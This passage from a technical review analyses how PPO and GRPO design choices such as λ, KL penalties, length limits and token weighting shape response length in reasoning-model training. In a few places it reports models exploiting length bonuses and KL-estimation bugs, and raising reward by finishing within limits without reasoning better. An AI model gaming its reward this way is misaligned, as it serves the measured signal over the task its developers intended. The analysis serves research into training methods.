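| 0.1 (too low) | 1 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 (too high) | 1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0.95, a value estimate that is too low makes answering now look better, although continuing would solve more problems. An estimate that is too high makes continuing look better, and would do so even if the extra tokens were useless. At λ = 1, continuing comes out ahead by the true difference of 0.2 with either estimate. The return is the same in every case, so the estimate's effect at λ = 0.95 is a bias in the update, not an incentive in the objective.

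### The collapse of response length under PPO

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe case of shortening. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of reasoning followed by an answer, then trained it with PPO on hard problems, including past ones from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and λ was 0.95.

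Responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and test scores fell with them. In runs with an 8,000-token context, PPO reached only 5.6% on recent AIME problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. The verifier checked only the answer, so Yuan and colleagues concluded that the shortening must come from the advantages.

They then plotted value estimates and advantages by position in the response, and found that advantages were biased further upwards for earlier tokens. They traced this to the common shortcut of starting the value network as a copy of a reward model. Both networks read text and output a number, but a reward model is trained to score only finished responses and tends to give unfinished text low scores. The estimates therefore rise as the response nears completion, even if the reasoning is poor. If they rise by 0.001 per token, a token far from the end gets an extra advantage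 of about 0.001/(1 − λ), which is 0.02 when λ = 0.95.

Yuan and colleagues attribute short responses to training that favors the early tokens. This explanation is incomplete because a bonus that is the same for every possible next token acts like a baseline and cancels on average.

If the value estimates for unfinished text are too low, ending the response has a higher advantage than continuing it, as in the first row of the table above. This difference could be the missing step in the explanation, but the paper does not measure it directly.

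The error also tends to persist during training. In standard PPO, the value network's training targets use the same λ, so the final reward enters the target for an early position $t$ with weight $\lambda^{T-t}$. Training then fits the early estimates mainly to later estimates and hardly at all to the final reward.

Yuan and colleagues made two fixes. The first, value pretraining, freezes the language model, samples responses from it and trains the value network on their actual final rewards before PPO begins. The second sets λ to 1 for the value network's targets and to a lower value, such as 0.95, for the advantages that train the language model. After value pretraining, length no longer collapsed even though the reward was the same, which confirms that the update had caused the collapse. With both fixes, the AIME score rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. With a context of 16,000 tokens, the score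 reached 48.8%, compared with 38.9% for GRPO.

The second repair's contribution is less clear. The paper reports a score of 29.4% without separate values of λ. Another comparison keeps the value network's λ at 1 and varies the language model's, with scores of 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The two runs that scored 29.4% also have identical scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If they are the same run, the 12.5-point drop measures the effect of raising the language model's λ from 0.99 to 1, not the harm from training the value network on decayed rewards.

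The good result at 0.95 shows that decay is not harmful in itself. The final reward had no direct influence on the early tokens in a response of thousands, yet training worked well once the value network had learned from real outcomes.

### Choosing λ for long responses

In a follow-up from the same company, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made λ depend on the length $\ell$ of the response:

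$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha \ell}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

The new rule sets λ to 0.9 for a response of 200 tokens, 0.975 for 800 and 0.9975 for 8,000. A fixed λ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about 20 tokens, since $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$, however long the response is. Under the new rule, the horizon is 5% of the response's length.

The full system, which combines seven changes to PPO, scored 60% on AIME 2024. Removing the length-dependent λ lowered this to 45%, removing the separate λ for the value network to 33%, and removing value pretraining to 11%. Plain PPO scored 5%, and its model ended up answering without any reasoning. These runs reproduce the collapse and the benefit of value pretraining, but they come from an overlapping team and use the same base model.

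Under the length-dependent rule, the final reward's weight at the first token of a long response is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is only 2 in a billion at α = 0.05. Most of the credit for early tokens in VAPO therefore still comes from value estimates, and the rule's benefit must come from basing each token's estimate on more of the tokens that follow it.

Other developers set λ to 1 and accept noisier updates. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters using PPO with a 0/1 reward and γ = λ = 1. Scores and response lengths rose together during training, and the largest model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024. In a comparison run at λ = 0.95, the training reward rose more slowly and fluctuated, and response length was unstable. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly reports that PPO performed considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly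 as well at λ = 1. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also uses λ = 1 for its PPO run.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that λ = 1 worked worst. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues did not pretrain their value network, and its output layer started from random numbers, so relying on its estimates would have hurt training. They also sampled 8,192 responses for each update of the language model, which averages out much of the extra noise at λ = 1.

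*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examines this second factor in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It tests the length-dependent rule with α at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.5. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. With 1,024 or more responses, GRPO beat PPO with α = 0.1, which relies heavily on value estimates, while the two versions that rely on them less matched GRPO. Larger batches reduce noise but not bias. In a simulated control task, where the researchers could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes, the heavily bootstrapped update also pointed further from that gradient as training went on.

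The best λ may be so close to 1 that a search over round numbers such as 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss it. In *Le Critique* (2026), λ = 0.999888 gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 on a collection of reasoning tasks, averaged over two runs. The researchers chose this value so that about 40% of the final reward would reach the first token of an 8,192-token response.

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) studied what goes wrong when λ is just below 1. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should have reached a reward of nearly 100%. With a modified PPO that limits the change in each token's probability, training was stable at λ = 1 but unstable at 0.99. The value network was giving estimates below 0 or above 1, which are impossible values for the expected reward when each reward is 0 or 1. Restricting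 its output to the range from 0 to 1 made training stable at λ = 0.99, and training the value network on final rewards helped further.

Developers often monitor how much of the variation in the value network's targets its estimates explain, but this check did not reveal the problem. Because the targets at λ = 0.99 contained the network's own earlier estimates, the figure quickly approached 100% even while training remained unstable. A value network can therefore appear accurate while it predicts actual outcomes badly.

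Qi and colleagues found that a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Training at λ = 1 avoided this drop but was slower. The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. The table compares how much of the final reward reaches the first token directly under each setting.

| Setting | Example | 200 tokens | 800 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
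|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | Common default | 0.004% | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| λ = 0.99 | Qi and colleagues | 14% | 0.03% | ≈ 0 |
| α = 0.05 | Yue and colleagues | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| α = 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| λ = 0.999888 | *Le Critique* | 98% | 91% | 41% |
| λ = 1 | Hu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |

### Fatemi's theorem about loss and length

Fatemi and colleagues argue that setting λ below 1 systematically affects response length, and that the sign of the reward determines the direction. Their Theorem 1 concerns the PPO loss, the number that training minimizes. Before the first update on a batch, the loss for a response is the negative of the average advantage of its tokens.

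To find that average, they add up the advantages of all $T$ tokens. The difference $\delta_t$ counts in full towards token $t$ and, with decay, towards every token before it, so its total weight is $(1-\lambda^t)/(1-\lambda)$. Late in a long response this is close to $1/(1-\lambda)$. Write $D$ for the last difference, $R - V(s_T)$, and suppose that no other difference is larger than $\epsilon$. Then, for λ below 1 and large $T$,

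$$L \approx -\frac{D}{T(1-\lambda)} + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}| \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}$$

Fatemi and colleagues assume that $D$ has the same sign as the reward. At λ = 0.95 and without the error term, the loss for a wrong response with $D = -0.5$ falls from 0.05 at 200 tokens to 0.0125 at 800, while the loss for a correct response with $D = 0.5$ rises from −0.05 to −0.0125 over the same lengths. They conclude that PPO favors long responses when the reward is negative and short ones when it is positive, and they make a related argument about GRPO.

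To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO at λ = 0.95 on four olympiad problems that the model had never solved, even with extensive sampling. Every response received a reward of −0.5, and the length limit was 20,000 tokens. Responses grew longer over training as the loss fell. The researchers call this direct evidence that minimizing the loss causes the growth.

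Because the reward was constant in this experiment, all responses had the same return, and neither the reward nor the objective favored longer ones. This suggests that the update made responses longer. The correlation between loss and length is weak evidence about the cause, because the formula divides by $T$ and the loss would fall if responses grew longer for any reason.

### From a smaller loss to a longer response

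The theorem compares the loss of responses with different lengths, but a policy gradient does not choose among responses by their loss. It takes the sampled responses and their advantages as fixed, and adjusts the probabilities of the tokens. The value of the loss can be a poor guide to that adjustment. If every token in every response had an advantage of −1, the loss would be 1. The average policy gradient would nevertheless be zero, because a constant advantage acts like a baseline. (Dividing each response's loss by its length does create a length preference, but that happens at λ = 1 too.)

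Comparing the advantages of stopping and continuing gives a sounder argument for part of the same conclusion. Suppose the model never solves a problem, so the reward is always −0.5, and the value estimate stays at −0.2. Stopping has an advantage of −0.3. At λ = 0.95, continuing for hundreds of tokens has an advantage of about 0, because the value estimate doesn't change and the final reward is too distant to have much effect. Training then makes stopping less likely, and responses get longer. At λ = 1, both choices have an advantage of −0.3, so training no longer favors continuing.

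This argument depends on the value estimate being wrong. Once the network has learned that the return is always −0.5, stopping and continuing both have an advantage of 0, so training no longer favors longer responses. Fatemi and colleagues expect a lasting error because their value network starts near zero and a penalty on changing it keeps its estimates too close to zero. An accurate estimate would also remove the effect on problems that the model sometimes solves. Correct endings would have positive advantages and wrong endings negative ones, and these would average to zero unless stopping at that point was better or worse than continuing.

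Another weakness is that the error term does not shrink as responses get longer, whereas the main term does. The main term is larger than the bound on the error only if $\epsilon$ is below $|D|/T$. With $D = 0.5$, this limit is about 0.0006 per token for 800 tokens and 0.000025 for 20,000 tokens. A value network that responds to the discovery of a mistake, or to a promising idea, will easily exceed this limit.

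The collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed shows that the theorem's error term can matter more than its main term. Plain PPO got only 5.6% of test problems right, so most training rewards were probably −1. The theorem predicts longer responses in that case, but they became much shorter. The steady rise in value estimates along each response caused the collapse, and that rise is part of the error term.

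The two results are compatible if the direction of the effect depends on whether the value estimates are too low or too high. A value network copied from a reward model may give unfinished text values that are too low, which would favor stopping. If the network instead starts near zero on problems where every response earns −0.5, its estimates are too high, which would favor continuing. Neither paper reports the advantages of stopping and continuing separately, so this explanation is untested.

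Fatemi and colleagues also warn against λ = 1, where their bound on the error grows in proportion to length. That bound is much too loose, because at λ = 1 the average advantage is exactly $R$ minus the average value estimate, which cannot grow with length if the estimates stay within a fixed range. In their run at λ = 1 on the never-solved problems, the value network's targets grew exponentially from about step 100, although the reward stayed at −0.5. Qi and colleagues derive that with a single final reward and γ = 1, each target should equal that reward, so the growth probably came from another part of the training setup. Hu and colleagues trained stably at λ = 1 with models up to twenty times larger.

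For positive rewards, the main evidence is a PPO run at λ = 0.95 on eight problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could sometimes solve. The model's responses on MATH-500 shortened from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. This fits the theorem, but responses also became shorter in Fatemi and colleagues' GRPO runs on sets of four AIME problems, even though GRPO has neither λ nor a value network.

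A simpler explanation for both methods is that the model's correct responses were already shorter. Before this training, they averaged 3,518 tokens on MATH-500, while wrong ones averaged 11,519. Making correct responses more likely would therefore shorten the average even if the update itself favored no particular length. *Cliff* (2026), which analyzes the probability of the end-of-response token instead of the loss, similarly concludes that GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones in a group are longer than the wrong ones.

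The later studies by Qi and colleagues and Wei and colleagues do not repeat the experiment on never-solved problems. A direct test would be to pretrain the value network until it predicted −0.5 throughout and then run PPO on the same four problems. If responses still grew, errors in the value estimates could not be the reason.

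## Per-token penalties and length limits

A reward at every token makes the return depend on length, even when γ = 1 and every value estimate is correct. A rule that changes the score of responses that reach the length limit has the same effect. Developers usually add these terms for other reasons, such as keeping the model close to its starting point or limiting the compute used for sampling.

### The KL penalty as a charge on length

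The penalty that developers usually add in human preference training measures drift from the starting model, or reference model, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over responses sampled from the current model, of the log of the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the penalty splits into one charge per token:

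$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{if } t<T\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $R$ is the outcome reward. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used β = 0.05 when they reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts.

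If the current model drifts by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the penalty is 200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1 for a 200-token response and 0.4 for an 800-token response. In the running example, the correct responses have returns of 0.9 and 0.6, and the wrong ones −0.1 and −0.4. The effect is the same as a fixed penalty of 0.0005 per token. Drift can be much larger. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs, the divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens.

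The charge depends on drift, though, and not on length itself. The policy that exactly maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

A long and a short correct response get the same factor $e^{1/\beta}$, so their relative likelihood is the same as before training. At this optimum both receive the same total penalty, so the long response drifts less per token. The penalty therefore keeps lengths near those of the reference model, which is one reason developers use strong KL penalties to limit verbosity. It favors short responses only while drift is spread fairly evenly over the tokens, for example after training has changed the model's style throughout.

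Many reasoning models are trained without a per-token penalty for moving away from the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty because training for long reasoning can move the model far from its starting point anyway.

### When a charge becomes a bonus

The true divergence is never negative, but a sampled estimate can be. For example, if the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 50% and the current model gives them 60% and 40%, the log-ratio is +0.18 when the current model samples the first token and −0.22 when it samples the second. Weighted by the current model's probabilities, these average to the true divergence of 0.02, but the model receives a small bonus whenever it samples the second token, which happens 40% of the time. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*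 describes this kind of estimate as unbiased but very noisy.

The bonuses do no systematic harm if the model samples from its full distribution, because the penalties outweigh them on average. Restricted sampling removes that guarantee. The *Training FAQ* for Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library warns about minimum lengths and about top-k sampling, which picks only from the k most probable tokens.

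With a minimum length, the sampler can't pick the end-of-response token until the response is long enough. Even if the model put 99% of its probability on ending, the sampler would have to pick another token. The model would give each token picked this way about a hundredth of the probability that the reference model gives it, so the log-ratio would be −4.6 and the bonus would be 0.23 at β = 0.05, which means five such tokens would add more reward than a correct answer.

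Hugging Face notes that a model may exploit such a bug more easily than it learns the real task, and recommends sampling from the full distribution with no minimum length. The forum post *Unstable PPO training* reports a KL estimate of −5,529.82, which the software flagged as a possible sign of a failing run. At β = 0.05, this estimate would add about 276 to the return. The same log shows an average probability ratio above $10^{15}$, so the run may also have had numerical problems.

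### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

When the KL penalty is part of the reward, each token's return includes the penalties on all later tokens, which the model can avoid by ending the response. (With PPO at λ = 0.95, which Huang and colleagues used, penalties more than about 20 tokens ahead count mainly through value estimates.) GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates it directly. The gradient pulls each next-token distribution, including the probability of ending, towards the reference model's, but it doesn't include each token's effect on later penalties, so the penalty no longer discourages longer responses.

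The effect of this choice also depends on how developers estimate the divergence. Let $r$ be the reference model's probability of the sampled token divided by the current model's. The simple estimate, K1, is $-\log r$. A popular alternative, K3, is $r - 1 - \log r$, which has the same average but is never negative. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimators in both places by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with RLOO.

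| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Gradient averages to zero, often unstable |
| K3 | Biased gradient, partial or full collapse | Gradient of a different divergence, stable training |

The two-token example suggests why K3 fails in the reward. K1 penalizes the token that has become more likely (60%) and rewards the other, which pushes both back towards 50%. K3 penalizes both, the first by 0.016 and the second by 0.027, so the update makes the second token even less likely and moves the model further from the reference.

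K1 in the reward gave better models than the other stable combination. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions. Shah and colleagues focus on accuracy and stability, so these results do not show how much the choice affects length.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derive that putting half the squared log-ratio in the loss gives the correct gradient for each token's own divergence. This version also leaves out a token's effect on later penalties, so it does not restore the penalty on length.

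GRPO averages within each response, so the penalty affects each token a quarter as strongly in an 800-token response as in a 200-token one. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) also divides by length, in a penalty that keeps a small model close to a stronger teacher. Both take the average in the loss. Averaging in the reward would subtract the same 0.0005 at 200 and 800 tokens in the running example, but it would also reward padding. Adding 600 tokens with no drift to the 200-token response would cut its average divergence from 0.01 to 0.0025 nats, while a summed penalty would stay the same.

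### Constants added to every token

Adding a constant $c$ to every token's reward shifts the undiscounted return by an amount proportional to length:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t + c) = G_1 + cT$$

A baseline cancels a constant added to the final reward, but not $cT$, which differs between responses to the same prompt. With $c = 0.001$, the correct 200-token response has a return of 1.2, and a wrong response longer than 1,200 tokens has a higher return. A negative $c$ favors stopping early.

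Some developers reward length on purpose. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) rewarded longer reasoning, whether or not the answer was right, to encourage exploration. Their models began to backtrack and check their work, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct improved by 10% on AIME 2024. However, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models can exploit length bonuses.

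A constant can also enter by accident, when code re-centers the rewards. Huang and colleagues describe an optional step called reward whitening, which rescales rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The code subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and then adds $\mu$ back without rescaling it:

$$\frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1-\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big)$$

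The last term is the same for every token. It affects length only if the code does not also add it to the padding after a short response. In a batch of 50-token summaries with final scores of 4.5 and negligible KL charges, $\mu$ is 0.09 and $\sigma$ is 0.63, so the constant is about −0.053. It subtracts 2.6 from the total reward of a 50-token summary and would subtract 1.3 from that of a 25-token one, compared with a rescaled final score of 7.1. If the mean reward were negative, the same code would favor longer summaries.

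Huang and colleagues found that whitening made summaries shorter and that a GPT judge preferred them less often. At matched lengths, the summaries did about equally well with and without whitening. A negative constant would explain this. PPO normalizes the advantages afterwards, which largely cancels the division by $\sigma$ and leaves the constant as the main difference. A run that adds back $\mu/\sigma$ instead of $\mu$ would remove the constant and could test this explanation.

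### Responses that reach the length limit

Every training run sets a maximum length, and a response that reaches it usually has no final answer. The table shows four ways to treat such responses, using the 20,480-token limit from *DAPO* and a verifier that gives 1 for correct answers and −1 for anything else.

| Treatment | Correct, 10,000 tokens | Correct, 18,432 tokens | Cut off at 20,480 tokens |
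|---|---|---|---|
| Score as a failure | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fixed penalty | Usual score | Usual score | Fixed value, such as −1 |
| Graded penalty | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Exclusion | 1 | 1 | No update |

**Scoring a response cut off at the length limit as a failure** favors any response that finishes within the limit, regardless of its length. A model still does better to leave some margin, because it cannot control its length exactly. The score also penalizes sound reasoning that needed more tokens.

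A model can raise its reward by finishing within the length limit more often, without reasoning any better. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which cut-off responses scored 0. Overall training accuracy rose from the start, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply over the first 100 steps, so the early gain came from finishing more often. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses initially hit a limit of 3,072 tokens, and that share fell during training. Part of such a drop may be unrelated to the limit, since Fatemi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often shortens responses early in training even without a length penalty.

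A fixed penalty is useful with a reward model because the model has no meaningful score for unfinished text. Huang and colleagues give such text a score of −1, which they call the "EOS trick" (EOS means end of sequence). They suspect that a similar rule explains why OpenAI's original summaries always ended within 48 tokens. The example command in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation still includes a penalty for a missing end token.

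A score of −1 discourages long responses only when a finished response would have earned more. Huang and colleagues show two finished summaries, from a model before reinforcement learning, that scored −3.4 and −4.0, so running past the limit would have earned more in those cases. The trick also does not encourage brevity below the limit, and their PPO summaries were generally longer than those from before reinforcement learning.

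**A graded penalty** lowers the reward gradually as a response nears the length limit, instead of all at once when it reaches the limit. In *DAPO*, the penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens, then grows by 1/4,096 per token until it reaches 1 at 20,480. Within that range, a shorter response scores higher than a longer one that is equally right or wrong, but correct responses still score at least 0 and wrong ones at most −1. *DAPO* also discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, which stops GRPO's division by the standard deviation from amplifying small length differences between those responses. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty, starting at 4,096 tokens.

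**Exclusion** leaves cut-off responses out of the update. Compared with scoring them as failures, it favors longer responses, and it also changes the objective. With a 0/1 reward, let $F$ be the probability that the model finishes in time and $C$ the probability that it finishes with a correct answer. Scoring cut-off responses as failures trains the model to raise $C$. If the baseline is the average reward of the finished responses, exclusion gives the gradient

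$$\nabla C - \frac{C}{F}\nabla F = F\,\nabla\!\left(\frac{C}{F}\right)$$

which raises accuracy among finished responses only. Suppose a model finishes 80% of its attempts at a problem and 48% of all attempts are correct. Its accuracy among finished responses is 60%. If half of its wrong attempts ran past the limit instead, that figure would rise to 75% without a single extra correct answer. If the baseline also counts cut-off responses as zeros, finished responses have a positive advantage on average, so the model still has some incentive to finish.

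### Measured effects of penalties and exclusion

*DAPO* reports gains from both exclusion and a graded penalty when training Qwen2.5-32B. Adding exclusion to plain GRPO raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. After another change, adding the graded penalty raised it from 38% to 41%. The changes were cumulative, so the figures do not show which treatment is better.

*VL Norm* (2025) compared them more directly, using a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Exclusion gave the longest responses and the graded penalty the shortest, as expected from the incentives, and neither improved accuracy. The penalty covered the last 2,048 tokens before the limit. If the limit was the paper's standard 3,072 tokens, the penalty started at 1,024 and covered two thirds of the permitted length, compared with a fifth in *DAPO*.

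The value of excluding cut-off responses seems to depend on why they reach the limit. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training techniques, tested exclusion on 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, many cut-off responses stopped mid-reasoning, and exclusion clearly improved accuracy. With a limit of 20,000, cut-off responses more often repeated themselves without ending. Exclusion then helped much less and made responses longer than in the run without it.

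With exclusion, responses became shorter at the 8,000-token limit. The update could reinforce only answers that fitted within the limit, which may have taught the model a more compact style. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also found that a limit of about 8,000 tokens shortened responses, from an average of over 5,000 tokens to around 4,000. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6% during this stage. But when training continued with a 16,000-token limit, accuracy reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8,000-token stage.

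The same researchers compared exclusion with a negative reward at four successive limits, for a 7-billion-parameter model. Exclusion helped clearly at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of responses were initially too long. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the negative reward gave more concise responses and better scores:

| Test | Exclusion | Negative reward |
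|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 45.1% | 48.0% |

The AIME 2024 difference is small relative to the standard deviation of each score, which the researchers put at 0.7 points. The programming results are stronger evidence. The negative reward also kept its lead on all four tests when the models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The Skywork developers reached a similar conclusion. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they trained without exclusion because it had brought no further improvement in later stages, at limits of around 32,000 tokens.

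## Averaging one score over many tokens

GRPO computes one advantage for a whole response but trains the model on individual tokens, so its designers had to choose how much weight to give each token. That choice doesn't change the reward or the return, so any effect it has on response length comes from an update bias.

For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, the first update on a new batch has the form

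$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of response $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage and $w_i$ is the weight on each of its tokens. Five common rules differ in how they set $w_i$.

### Five ways to weight a token

GRPO averages within each response first (sequence averaging), so $w_i = 1/T_i$. Each token has a weight of 1/200 in a 200-token response and 1/800 in an 800-token response. Liu and colleagues' variant, Dr. GRPO, replaces the response length $T_i$ with a fixed number $C$, such as the maximum length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. *DAPO* uses token averaging, which divides the sum over all tokens in the group by their number, $N$. This makes $w_i = G/N$, or one divided by the group's average response length.

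GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), a method from 2025, also changes the probability ratio. GRPO calculates a ratio for each token, whereas GSPO uses a single ratio for the whole response $y_i$ to the prompt $x$:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i}$$

The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. It also puts a factor of $1/T_i$ into the gradient, so at the first update GSPO weights tokens exactly as GRPO does. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) cancel this factor by multiplying each response's term by the response's length, so their method, LUSPO, has $w_i = 1$.

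The table applies the rules to the running example, in which the group has 2,000 tokens in total. It uses $C = 1{,}000$ for Dr. GRPO.

| Rule | Token weight, 200-token response | Token weight, 800-token response | Total weight, 200-token response | Total weight, 800-token response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/200 | 1/800 | 1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| DAPO | 1/500 | 1/500 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
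| GSPO | 1/200 | 1/800 | 1 | 1 |
| LUSPO | 1 | 1 | 200 | 800 |

Only the ratios within a row matter for length. A developer can adjust the learning rate to offset a difference in scale between rows. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work for Dr. GRPO.

DAPO gives every token in a group the same weight, but that weight varies between groups. If one of the wrong responses had 3,200 tokens instead of 800, the weight of every token in the group would fall from 1/500 to 1/1,100. Each token therefore counts for less when the prompt leads to long responses.

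### How sequence averaging lengthens wrong answers

The true policy gradient sums over tokens without dividing by response length. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change its direction, but weighting responses differently can.

Suppose the model has written 199 tokens of an answer that will be wrong whatever it does next. It is equally likely to stop at token 200 or to continue to token 800, and both responses have an advantage of −1. With equal weights, training pushes down stopping and continuing by the same amount. Because their probabilities must sum to 1, neither changes. Under sequence averaging, the push on stopping is −1/200, or −0.005, and the push on continuing is −1/800, or −0.00125. Relative to the average of the two, stopping loses about 0.0019 and continuing gains as much, so the model learns to keep writing.

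If the answer will be right whether the model stops or continues, the signs reverse and the model learns to stop. Sequence averaging therefore shortens correct responses and lengthens wrong ones, as Liu and colleagues argued.

This works only to the extent that the model can tell the two situations apart. If it can't, both pushes act on the same decision and tend to cancel, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. Liu, Yin and colleagues also consider the positive and negative contributions roughly balanced in GRPO, so they conclude that the bias has no great effect there. But the effects on length need not balance, because a correct response of 200 tokens can shrink by at most 200 tokens, while a wrong one can grow up to the length limit.

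### What happens when the division is removed

In the Qwen2.5-1.5B experiment from the first section, responses grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising quickly, and their lengths diverged only later. When Liu and colleagues tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks, wrong responses were much shorter after training with Dr. GRPO, as the derivation predicts. Dr. GRPO also reduced the growth in length in a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

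High accuracy did not require very long responses. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight GPUs, with responses limited to 3,000 tokens. The model's average score on the five benchmarks rose from 38.2% to 51.4%, and it solved 43.3% of AIME 2024. They give no GRPO result for the same recipe, so these scores do not measure how much the bias lowers accuracy.

The bias also appears in PPO code. Liu and colleagues checked five public implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by the response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training text has the same length and the division is harmless. One of the five was the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the bias may also have contributed to the growth in length that Hu and colleagues saw with it.

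A separate measurement suggests that the bias cannot explain most of the growth in the best-known case. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first teaching it to imitate good answers. Liu and colleagues gave both models 500 MATH problems and measured the average length of their responses in characters:

| | Base model | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
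| Correct responses | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong responses | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

Sequence averaging should shorten correct responses, yet they lengthened as much as wrong ones. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero solved many problems that the base model had got wrong, so the problems it still got wrong were harder. The comparison also excludes responses that reached the length limit. Even so, an eightfold increase in the length of correct responses must have another cause, unless the model learned to write more when it was wrong and this carried over to correct responses.

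The predicted length gap between correct and wrong responses did appear in a smaller model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with several methods and tracked the average lengths of correct and wrong responses. Wrong responses became much longer than correct ones under sequence averaging and under DRPO, which also divides by length.

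Nohara and colleagues link the problem to how much length varies among responses to the same prompt. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the average early in training, so the weights $1/T_i$ differed widely and training was unstable. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long reasoning, the standard deviation was 45% of the average, and both methods trained stably.

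Another test by Nohara and colleagues suggests that penalizing long wrong responses is important for controlling length. They tried GFPO, which samples 16 responses and trains only on some of them, in this case the eight shortest. Average length increased during training and later exceeded that of a run with token averaging and no length control. They suggest this happened because discarding long responses also discards the long failures that training would otherwise have made less likely.

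### Why GSPO shortens responses

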